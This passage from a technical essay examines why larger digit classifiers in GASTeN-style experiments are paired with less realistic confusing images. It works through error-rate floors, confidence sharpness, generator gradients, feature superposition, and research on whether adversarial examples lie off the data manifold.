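| Filters in first block | Error rate | Lowest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15% | 2.51 nats |
| 2 | 5.63% | 2.88 nats |
| 4 | 3.68% | 3.30 nats |

MNIST has about 1,900 test images of these two digits, so the error rates correspond to about 155, 107 and 70 mistakes. Chance variation in those counts could shift each floor by about 0.1 nats, much less than the 0.8-nat difference between the smallest and largest classifiers.

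Teixeira and colleagues don't make this calculation. It uses KL divergence rather than FID, and the two needn't rise together, though both can be high even if every image in the set is a genuine digit. In the calculation, size has no effect of its own, because two classifiers with the same error rate have the same floor, however many parameters they have.

In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) provide some evidence that accuracy matters when size is constant. They trained five classifiers on each of three datasets, one of handwritten digits, one of faces, and one of photographs of bedrooms and churches. The classifiers all had the same simple design, with about 300,000 parameters, but were trained differently. For example, one was trained for a single epoch, and two were trained on images with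 visible noise.

Instead of changing pixels, Buzhinsky and colleagues changed the latent code, the list of numbers that a generator turns into an image. They found a code $l$ for each real image, shrank it slightly towards the centre of the latent space, and searched for the smallest change $\Delta l$ that made the classifier mislabel

$$G\!\left(\frac{l}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}} + \Delta l\right)$$

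The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the amount of shrinking, and shrinking keeps the search among more typical codes. A classifier is more robust in this sense if fooling it requires a larger change.

For faces and scenes, more accurate classifiers were generally more robust to changes in the latent code. Accuracy wasn't linked in the same way to robustness against ordinary pixel perturbations. On faces, one of the classifiers trained with noise withstood pixel changes about 3.5 times as large as a normally trained classifier could. But the two had similar accuracies (96.8% and 97.5%), and the latent changes needed to fool them were almost the same size (0.096 and 0.097).

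Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that accuracy measures how often a classifier fails on random natural images, while latent robustness measures how easily an attacker can find a natural image on which it fails. A simple case shows why a more accurate classifier might also be more robust in this sense. If latent codes follow a standard Gaussian and all the mistakes lie beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the centre, the error rate is $\Phi(-d)$, the share of a Gaussian more than $d$ standard deviations below its mean. The boundary is then 1.40 standard deviations from the centre for an error rate of 8.15%, and 1.79 for an error rate of 3.68%. An attacker starting from a typical image therefore has to go further, into rarer images, to fool the more accurate classifier. Real boundaries need not be flat in latent space, so these distances are only illustrative.

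The results for digits are less clear, which matters because all the GASTeNv2 evidence comes from digits. Even the smallest successful changes to the latent code were large enough to move it outside the region of latent space the generator was trained on. Classifiers that were more robust in latent space also tended to be more robust to pixel changes. With the milder shrinking, the classifier that was most robust for reconstructed digits had the second-lowest accuracy, 98.3%, though the differences were small.

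### Sharper confidence

The error rate measures how often the classifier mislabels images, but GASTeN is designed to generate images for which the classifier's output is near 0.5. The number of real digits with such outputs also depends on how sharply the output changes across the decision boundary.

Suppose each image is a single number $x$. Half of the images come from a Gaussian centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's output is

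$$C(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}$$

For any positive $k$, the boundary is at $x = 0$ and the error rate is 2.3%. Changing $k$ changes only the confidence. The output lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when $|x|$ is less than $\ln(1.5)/k$, or about $0.405/k$. If generated images have to stay in that band, the floor is as follows:

| $k$ | Band around the boundary | Share of real images | Lowest possible KL divergence |
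|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.405 | 4.7% | 3.05 nats |
| 4 | ±0.101 | 1.1% | 4.51 nats |

The floor rises by almost 1.5 nats even though the two classifiers label every image the same way. The sharper classifier, with $k = 4$, is the best possible one, because its output equals the true probability that an image came from the second class. The classifier with $k = 1$ is underconfident. It outputs only 0.88 at the centre of the second class, where the true probability is above 0.999.

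The Fréchet distance also rises in this case, but less steeply than the KL divergence. With $x$ as the only feature, the squared distance between the real images in the band and the whole dataset is about 4.0 for $k = 1$ and 4.7 for $k = 4$. The two measures can also disagree, because images from two very thin slices around $x = 2.24$ and $x = -2.24$ would have nearly the same mean and spread as the data, which would make their Fréchet distance close to 0 but their KL divergence very large.

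GASTeN doesn't put every image in the band. If a share $s$ of the generated images lies in $R$, the lowest possible divergence is

$$s \ln\frac{s}{p(R)} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p(R)}$$

which reduces to $-\ln p(R)$ when $s = 1$. With the restored layers and the confusion distance, $s$ was 67.6% for the one-filter classifier and 46.0% for the four-filter one. Teixeira and colleagues don't report what share of real digits had outputs in the band. If it was 4.7% for the smaller classifier and 1.1% for the larger, as in the example, the floors would be 1.45 and 1.39 nats. With the original layers, they would be 0.26 and 0.29. In both cases the lower share of confusing images almost cancels the effect of the narrower band. Sharper confidence would then do little to explain the higher FIDs, unless the real bands differed more than the ones in the example.

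Larger classifiers aren't always sharper. The AmbiGANs study includes one relevant comparison of two large networks, ConvNext, which is convolutional, and ViT, which is a transformer. Teixeira and colleagues adapted both, already trained on other images, to tasks with two classes. They then tested them on ambiguous images from a generator trained against 50 small classifiers. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and ACD on the ambiguous ones.

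| Dataset | ConvNext accuracy | ViT accuracy | ConvNext ACD | ViT ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 9s and 8s | 99.95% | 99.07% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Dresses and T-shirts | 98.30% | 93.97% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 95.38% | 90.63% | 0.49 | 0.41 |

An ACD of 0.48 means outputs around 0.02 or 0.98, so ConvNext was almost certain about images that were meant to be impossible to classify. It was more accurate than ViT on all three datasets, and also more overconfident. The study also defines a hubris score, which runs from 0 (no overconfidence) to 1. On the digits, ConvNext scored 0.97 and ViT scored 0.89. ConvNext was also more overconfident than ViT on a set of ambiguous digits made by another group.

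Teixeira and colleagues suggest that deeper networks such as ConvNext may amplify confidence by reinforcing features from layer to layer. Comparing two networks of different designs can't establish this, and the study doesn't give their sizes. The images' ambiguity was also measured only with the 50 small classifiers. ConvNext may have detected real differences that the small networks missed, which would partly justify its confidence. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 classifiers may not represent the boundaries of all other classifiers.

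The same study has some evidence that individual images did not get worse. When the 50 classifiers joined the training, the FID for digits rose from 3.19 to 17.67, but a separate score for image quality stayed about the same (0.82 before and 0.83 after). For clothing, FID rose from 11.77 to 33.96 while the quality score improved from 0.74 to 0.80. We would expect this if the generator had moved towards rare images without a loss of quality. But neither measure was designed for ambiguous images, so human judgement would be more reliable.

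### A generator that can't keep up

The floors describe an ideal generator, but GASTeN's generator is a small network that learns from the classifier's gradients. If the classifier's last step is the squashing function, the gradient includes the factor $C(1-C)$, which is 0.25 on the boundary and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain.

In the example with two Gaussians, the slope of the output with respect to $x$ is $kC(1-C)$. At $x = 2$, where a typical clear image lies, the slope is 0.105 for $k = 1$ and 0.0013 for $k = 4$, about 80 times smaller. On the boundary, the slope is 0.25 for $k = 1$ and 1 for $k = 4$. A generator training against a sharp classifier therefore gets a very small gradient while its images are clear and a large one once they approach the boundary.

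Weak gradients on clear digits can't by themselves explain the GASTeNv2 results. If the classifier barely influenced training, the discriminator would dominate and the generator would keep drawing clear, realistic digits. ACD would then be higher against the larger classifier and FID should be lower, but both were higher.

The steep slope near the boundary is a better candidate explanation. With the confusion distance, the push reverses direction at 0.5 without getting weaker, so one update can move an image across the boundary and the next can move it back. That could disrupt how the generator draws images without moving them much closer to the boundary. The Gaussian loss should reduce the problem because its push fades near 0.5, yet FID rose more under that loss, so the evidence for this explanation is also weak.

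The generator may also be too small. A network that can draw clear 5s and 3s may not be able to draw a convincing range of shapes between them. This would fit the earlier observations that images near the boundary scored no worse than the rest, and that the much larger StyleGAN2 learned to fool several large detectors with no rise in FID.

However, a weak generator explains why realism falls when the task gets harder, but not why a larger classifier makes the task harder. One of the other explanations also has to be true, and the generator's weakness would then make the drop in realism larger.

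### Features that overlap less

The last explanation concerns what happens inside the classifier. A feature is a property that a network detects, such as a curved stroke. A common model treats a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another.

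Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey research on the idea and list adversarial vulnerability among the things that it was proposed to explain. If the network reads a feature $j$ by measuring the layer's activity $h$ along that feature's direction $v_j$, which has length 1, it gets

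$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from other features, each weighted by its overlap with $v_j$. Ordinary images contain few features at once, so the interference is usually small. But an attacker can add small amounts of many features, chosen so that they all push the reading in the same direction.

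A wider layer could reduce this weakness. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so if the number of features stays the same, interference falls as the layer gets wider. An attacker would then have to change the image more.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability, but didn't vary network size. Their small networks all compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

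They also found an effect in the other direction: adversarial training reduced superposition in the small networks. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high without it. The only full-scale model they tested was ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, in versions trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. They could not control superposition in these versions or measure it directly, so they trained a second network to reconstruct ResNet18's activity from a few features at a time. It made smaller errors on the more robust versions. They took this as a sign of less superposition, but acknowledge that adversarial examples could have other causes too.

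Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did vary width in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their simplest task, the input is a list of numbers divided into one group per class. The correct class is the group with the largest total, so they could recompute it after every attack. The network had to pass all the information through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because every change that switched the prediction also switched the true class.

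With narrower layers, attacks succeeded often. The table shows how many inputs the network still classified correctly after an attack of fixed size.

| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding has the larger effect, but at the same level of crowding, the wider layer did better in three of the four columns. Widening a layer without adding classes also reduces crowding. The network with 2 units and 8 classes kept 11.1% accuracy under attack, while the one with 5 units and 10 classes kept 87.2%.

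Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When they widened this layer from 2 units to 10 on CIFAR-10, the average overlap between the directions for different classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58.7% to 89.3%. Overlap also fell when they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, whose accuracy varied less with width.

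These experiments widened a single layer and kept the number of classes fixed. A larger network may also learn more features, in which case the overlap between them might not fall. Stevinson and colleagues make this point and expect superposition to persist in large models. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

It is also unclear how superposition would affect the digit classifiers in GASTeNv2. With only two classes, the class directions needn't interfere with each other, so any interference would have to be between features in the convolutional layers, such as strokes. Teixeira and colleagues didn't measure this. Less interference could also reduce ordinary mistakes. In a simple model with strong superposition, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) derives a loss that can fall in proportion to 1/width. Fewer ordinary mistakes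 might then be one result of less interference, rather than a separate reason that larger classifiers need less realistic images.

Even if larger classifiers have less interference, the images that confuse them needn't be less realistic. In the task with groups of numbers, removing the interference left only inputs whose true class had changed. The equivalent for digits would be a classifier that outputs 0.5 only for digits that are truly halfway between a 5 and a 3. Such digits would be rare and perhaps harder to generate, but they could look natural. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues measured realism, so their results support the idea that larger changes may be necessary, but don't show that the resulting images look worse.

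### Telling the explanations apart

Experiments that change one thing at a time would tell most of these explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation, if it is the main one, predicts about the FID gap between images made against small and large classifiers.

| Main cause | Equalise confidence | Equalise accuracy | Use a stronger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer natural failures | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
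| Sharper confidence | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Poor gradients | Gap narrows | Gap remains | Gap may narrow |
| Generator too small | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |
| Less feature overlap | Gap remains | Gap may narrow | Gap remains |

Researchers can easily change a classifier's confidence without changing its decisions. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's total before squashing, they can replace the output $\sigma(f(x))$ with $\sigma(f(x)/T)$ for some positive number $T$. A $T$ above 1 brings outputs closer to 0.5 but never moves an image across the boundary. In the example with two Gaussians, $T = 4$ turns the sharp classifier into the cautious one. For the digit classifiers, researchers could choose $T$ separately for each size so that the same share of real digits gets an output between 0.4 and 0.6. The floor for images in that band would then be the same for every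 size.

Rescaling also changes the gradients, so a smaller gap could come from either the wider band or the new gradients. To distinguish these causes, researchers could train the generator on the rescaled output but compute FID only on images for which the original output is between 0.4 and 0.6. That band would be as narrow as before, so any improvement in FID would have to come from better gradients.

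Researchers could equalise accuracy by adjusting how long each classifier trains. They would also need classifiers of the same size with different accuracies, as Buzhinsky and colleagues had. If FID varied with accuracy among classifiers of the same size, but didn't vary with size among classifiers of equal accuracy, the number of parameters would have no effect on FID apart from its effect on accuracy. Training time also affects confidence, so each classifier's confidence would need rescaling. Researchers should train several classifiers of each kind, starting from different random weights.

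A stronger generator could have more filters or a longer first stage of training, while the classifiers stayed the same. Its FID should be measured on an equal number of images and at an equal ACD, since it might otherwise produce more confusing images instead of more realistic ones.

Running each classifier on real 5s and 3s would answer part of the question without a generator. The share of outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 would give the true value of $p(R)$ for confusing images. If that share were nearly equal across the three classifier sizes, the floor could not explain the rise in FID.

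If a gap remained after equalising confidence and accuracy and improving the generator, feature overlap would be a more plausible cause. The best test would change the overlap without changing the number of parameters. Stevinson and colleagues did something close to this in their simplest task by keeping one class's direction at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. Doing the same for the strokes of a digit would be harder, because researchers would first have to find which directions represent them.

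## Are adversarial examples off the data manifold?

The rise in FID with classifier size could be used to argue for the off-manifold hypothesis. Larger classifiers make fewer mistakes on real digits, and the images that confuse them are less realistic, as measured by FID. On this argument, a good classifier fails only far from the data, so its failures must lie off the data manifold.

Ordinary large networks don't behave like that. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, so it fails on images very close to the data.

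Under the hypothesis, failures lie off the manifold but still close to real images, like the 7 with a faint checkerboard over it. If larger classifiers failed only far from the data, perturbation attacks would stop working on them.

### Gaps in the inference

The calculation from error rates showed that the real digits a classifier mislabels become less typical as a set when the classifier improves. They all still lie on the manifold, because people wrote them. A set of images can therefore score worse even when every image in it is on the manifold.

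Confusing images raise a separate problem. A person can turn a 3 into a 5 by gradually moving the upper stroke, and every digit along the way could be somebody's handwriting. Let $x(s)$ be these digits, with $s$ running from 0 for a clear 3 to 1 for a clear 5. If the classifier labels both ends correctly, then

$$C(x(0)) < 0.5 < C(x(1))$$

The output of a neural network like these changes continuously with the image, so it can't jump over 0.5. Somewhere along the path there is a digit with $C(x(s)) = 0.5$.

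Every such classifier therefore has confusing images on the manifold, whatever its capacity. The argument assumes a path of plausible digits between the two classes, which seems safe for handwriting. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that even a 7 and a 1 can be indistinguishable. The path might cross a poor classifier's decision boundary at a digit that is plainly a 5, and a very good classifier's at one that is truly ambiguous. Capacity can change which realistic images are confusing and how common they are.

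The off-manifold hypothesis concerns misclassified images, which GASTeN doesn't aim to produce. The classifier probably misclassified some of GASTeN's images, but Teixeira and colleagues didn't record each image's true class, so nobody can tell which ones.

A generator that produces unrealistic images also doesn't prove that no realistic ones exist, as the comparison between the original and restored layers showed.

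### What the evidence would have to look like

An experiment on classifier size could still support the hypothesis, but it would need misclassified images whose true class people agree on. It would also need to measure how far these images are from the manifold, and do the same for correctly classified images from the same generator.

An attacker can fool a small classifier without leaving the manifold, because it mislabels many real digits. Once a classifier is nearly perfect, it mislabels hardly any, so most of the images that still fool it would be off the manifold. As classifiers grow, a search confined to the manifold should therefore succeed less often. A search free to leave it should keep succeeding with changes about as small as before, so we shouldn't expect adversarial examples to lie steadily farther from the manifold.

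Even that pattern could come from the classifier's accuracy rather than its size. But unlike a single FID for the whole set, it would distinguish a classifier with off-manifold weaknesses from one that is just harder to fool.

Several studies have run the two kinds of search side by side, though none of them varied the size of the classifier.

### Attacks leave the manifold

Early support for the hypothesis came from PixelDefend, a defence that Yang Song and co-authors proposed in 2017. They used a generative model that assigns a probability to every image. According to Xiao and colleagues, the adversarial examples had low probability under this model. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because rare but genuine digits also have low probability.

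Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured distance from the manifold directly. They built a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Because they made the images, they knew the manifold exactly. For a given letter and typeface, it is the set of images that the allowed transformations can produce.

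They then attacked a small convolutional network, letting the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For each adversarial example $\tilde{x}$, they searched for the closest image on the manifold, $\pi(\tilde{x})$. The search almost always returned the original test image $x$, so that

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \approx \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2$$

The change was almost at a right angle to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues got similar results on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. There they had to approximate the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

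This is good evidence about where adversarial examples are, but weaker evidence about why they work. The transformations in FONTS have six degrees of freedom, and the images have 784 pixels. A random change to the pixels would on average have only $6/784$, or 0.8%, of its squared length along the manifold. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold almost at a right angle, yet it fools classifiers far less often than an attack of the same size. To test whether leaving the manifold matters, one has to keep the attack on the manifold and see whether it still succeeds.

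### Keeping the attack on a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats ran that test on a dataset they call Squiggles. Each image is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve by adding up sine waves. A program then takes 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the picture. So the manifold is known, and the program can compute the correct label for any image on it.

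They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new images. The task isn't trivial, since the same network got only 89.35% when they trained it on about 33,000 images.

They attacked this network in two ways. The first attack changed pixels and limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see. The second changed the 1,200 numbers behind the curve, so every result was a properly drawn squiggle. The program recomputed the true label after each of these changes, and an attack counted only if the network's answer was wrong for the new curve.

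| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training, pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Ordinary training, best on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Training with pixel noise, pixel attack | 92.84% |

Keeping the search on the manifold cut the error rate under attack from 87% to about 5%. In a follow-up test of the same idea, shown in the last row, Kindermans and Staats added random noise with an average length of about 4.8 to the training images, so that images within 0.15 of a clean squiggle were well inside the region the network had trained on. The pixel attack then mostly failed. Noise might help for other reasons, such as making the network's output change more gradually, so this test is less specific than the on-manifold one.

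The 94.8% probably overstates the network's robustness to on-manifold attacks. Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits on how far the attack could move, and it did best at a fairly small one (0.075) and worse at larger ones. An ideal attacker would never do worse with a larger limit, because it could still reach every image within the smaller one. Kindermans and Staats explain that larger moves often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. When the network's answer changed to match the new true label, the attack caused no error. A search designed to hold the true label fixed might have found more mistakes.

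The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on hard images. To measure difficulty, Kindermans and Staats estimated how far the 1,200 numbers had to change before the true label flipped. The label flipped within the smallest distance they tested for 6% of ordinary squiggles, compared with 53% of those that the network got wrong without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were between these two groups. But the pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves, including curves with a large, obvious loop.

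If a very accurate classifier's realistic failures are mostly near the true boundary between classes, then the realistic images that fool it will tend to be hard for people too. Using GASTeN to look for such a classifier's realistic mistakes would then be much the same as looking for truly ambiguous images. A one-filter classifier that gets 8% of digits wrong is far from that stage.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

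Other studies found many failures on a manifold, or on something close to one. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and co-authors found adversarial examples on a manifold that was known exactly, because their data lay on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space.

The geometry of the sphere helps to explain this. Take a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap that covers a share $\mu$ of it. Any one coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cap starts at a height $h$ given by

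$$\Phi(-h\sqrt{n}) = \mu$$

A typical point has a height near 0 and must move a distance of about $h$ to reach the cap. In 500 dimensions, $h$ is 0.14 for an error rate of one in a thousand and 0.21 for one in a million, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. So even a classifier that almost never fails has an error fairly close to nearly every point. No other error region of the same size keeps the other points farther away than a cap does.

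On this account, improving a classifier pushes its on-manifold failures further away, but very slowly. In the example, making it a thousand times more accurate increases the distance by only 50%.

Kindermans and Staats object that a point on such a sphere isn't a picture, so the idea of a change too small to see doesn't apply. The sphere also has almost as many dimensions as the space around it (499 out of 500), whereas the off-manifold hypothesis assumes that images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

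For real images, researchers must use a learned manifold. Defense-GAN, another defence from the same period as PixelDefend, replaced each incoming image with the closest one a GAN could produce and classified that instead. If adversarial examples exist only off the manifold, this should remove them. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers defeated both defences. The attack on Defense-GAN searched the GAN's output for images that closely resembled a given digit but that the classifier mislabelled. Even a perfect version of the defence would have passed on the images it found unchanged.

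Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on a larger scale. Their generator attack starts from the random inputs that reproduce a given image and changes them until the classifier makes a mistake. The generator also receives the true class, which is supposed to keep the image's class from changing. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary images, on images altered by pixel attacks, or on images from the generator attack.

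| Dataset | Training images | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | Pixel attacks | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | Generator attacks | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | Pixel attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| | Generator attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | Pixel attacks | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | Generator attacks | 0.03% | 27.53% |

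Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, but their results hardly support this for networks with ordinary training. Both attacks fooled those networks nearly every time, and the generator attack did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet and MNIST. The generator attack did much better than the pixel attack only against networks that had learned to resist pixel attacks by training on them.

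The comparison is also uneven because the limit on the generator attack applies to the generator's inputs, so the resulting image can differ greatly from the original. The generator might also produce an image of the wrong class or one off the true manifold, as GANs with excellent FIDs apparently often do.

Xiao and colleagues ran a second test to deal with the first problem. For each CIFAR-10 class, they found the directions in which images vary most and least, then restricted attacks of the same size to one group of directions at a time. Against a network with ordinary training, attacks reduced accuracy to 12% when confined to the 500 most variable directions and to 22% when confined to the 500 least variable. An unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%. For an adversarially trained network, they report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%, but their text and heading disagree about which figure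 belongs to which group.

The 500 most variable directions are a poor substitute for the manifold, though. They span a flat space, and most images in it are smooth blurs that no camera would produce, so an attack can stay in the space and still leave the manifold. The test does show that attacks don't depend on directions in which real images hardly vary.

### Errors that more data removes

Stutz and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that pixel attacks and on-manifold attacks exploit different weaknesses, and that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data similar to its training data.

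Their definition is strict about the true class. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ is an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier mislabels even though

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other class } y'$$

Here $p$ is the true probability under the data distribution. A digit exactly halfway between a 5 and a 3 doesn't qualify. Anything that qualifies has some chance of appearing in real data, and would count as a test error if it did.

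To test the idea, they trained the same network on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five random starts for each amount. More data lowered the test error, and on-manifold attacks then succeeded less often. The link was clear for FONTS and EMNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was less accurate. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed as the test error fell.

Xiao and colleagues' results fit this division well. On MNIST, training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against the generator attack, and training on generator attacks gave none against pixel changes. A network trained on both kept about 96% accuracy against each. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, training against one should have given more protection against the other.

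Kindermans and Staats found on-manifold errors for only about 5% of squiggles, while the generator attack fooled the ordinary MNIST network on nearly 90% of digits. Part of this gap could come from imperfect generators that stray off the manifold, and part from the amount of training data, because the squiggle network was trained on 66 million images and MNIST has 60,000. Generators can't be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold errors in FONTS, where the manifold is exact and the training sets were small. Running the on-manifold attack on squiggle networks trained with less data would help separate the two causes.

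If Stutz and colleagues are right, a larger classifier should have fewer on-manifold failures to the extent that it makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but pixel attacks on it needn't become any harder. However, Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of data, and they note that the relationship between accuracy and robustness can differ between architectures.

The most plausible reason a larger classifier would be fooled by less realistic images is that it is more accurate. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes on natural images, but it may fail just as often on images off the data manifold. A generator that has to produce misclassified images is then more likely to find them off the manifold. This would link capacity to the off-manifold hypothesis, but the link works through accuracy and applies to misclassified images, for which nobody has measured the relation between capacity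 and realism.

### A tilted boundary

None of this explains why a classifier that is accurate on the manifold fails so close to it. In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed a geometric explanation, which they call boundary tilting. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the decision boundary is tilted relative to the data manifold, so it passes close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary.

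Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose every real image has $y = 0$, with one class around $x = -1$ and the other around $x = 1$. A linear classifier picks the second class whenever

$$x + ty > 0$$

Since $y$ is always 0 for real images, $t$ makes no difference to how the classifier labels them. It does change how far the boundary is from the point $(1, 0)$, which is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

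When $t = 0$, the boundary is upright and the distance is 1. When $t = 20$, the distance is 0.05, and the shortest path to the boundary moves 0.0025 along the data and 0.05 away from them. This path is almost at a right angle to the data, as Stutz and colleagues observed in FONTS.

Boundary tilting also explains why accuracy and resistance to pixel attacks can be unrelated. Test images have $y = 0$ too, so the tilt doesn't affect test error. Training doesn't correct the tilt either. In a linear model, gradient descent changes only the weights whose inputs are sometimes nonzero in the training data, so $t$ keeps its initial value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks it.

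The account makes no firm prediction about capacity. A larger classifier could have a steeper tilt if it uses faint, unreliable patterns to get the last few training images right, or a gentler one if its training favours small weights. In either case, its boundary could still cross the manifold in a sensible place, where images look natural. A generator that produced unrealistic images against a strongly tilted classifier would have reached the boundary by leaving the manifold, and the images wouldn't need to be far from real ones. In the example, this route is 20 times shorter than the one along the data.

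### Counting a classifier's dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole region that a classifier assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of images that it puts in that class with high confidence:

$$\text{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from this set, the researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of the class until that probability exceeds 0.9.

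They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The first estimate equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and $D$ if it is spread evenly over all $D$ directions. The second compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are nearly equal, because most of the volume of a ball around a point is near the ball's surface. The second estimate needs an enormous number of samples, so for the networks it gives only a lower bound.

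The two dimension estimates are about 10 and 20 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060 and at least 500 for the WideResNet-28-10. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the region the network classifies as "cat" fills so much of the image space that every image of a dog or aeroplane is very close to it.

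They support this with a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and falls steadily as $d$ rises. In their simulation, the squared distance dropped from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those that used every dimension.

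Eighteen real CIFAR-10 networks showed the same trend. Those with higher accuracy under attack had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and a random image had to move further to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds of the lowest dimension and close to zero for those of the highest. But even the most robust networks had manifolds with a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs.

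The participation ratio measures how the samples are spread, not the dimension of the set they come from. A set defined by $p(c \mid x) > 0.9$ always has all 3,072 dimensions, because if one image is in it, so are all images close enough to that one. The samples start as noise, which is spread evenly in every direction. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the WideResNet's.

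If small changes to the starting noise are enough to get the required output from a network, each sample stays close to that noise, and the measured dimension stays close to that of noise. The link between low distance and high dimension is then partly a result of how the samples were made. Tests on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, raise the same concern, because the measured dimension was no different for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. The link with accuracy under attack is harder to dismiss, since those scores came from separate tests on real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also checked that the distance from noise to a perceptual manifold closely tracks the distance from photographs.

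They report no results on model size. Accuracy alone doesn't shrink a classifier's perceptual manifolds, because those of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet span over 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. By their account, extra capacity would make a classifier harder to fool only if it lowered the dimension of these manifolds.

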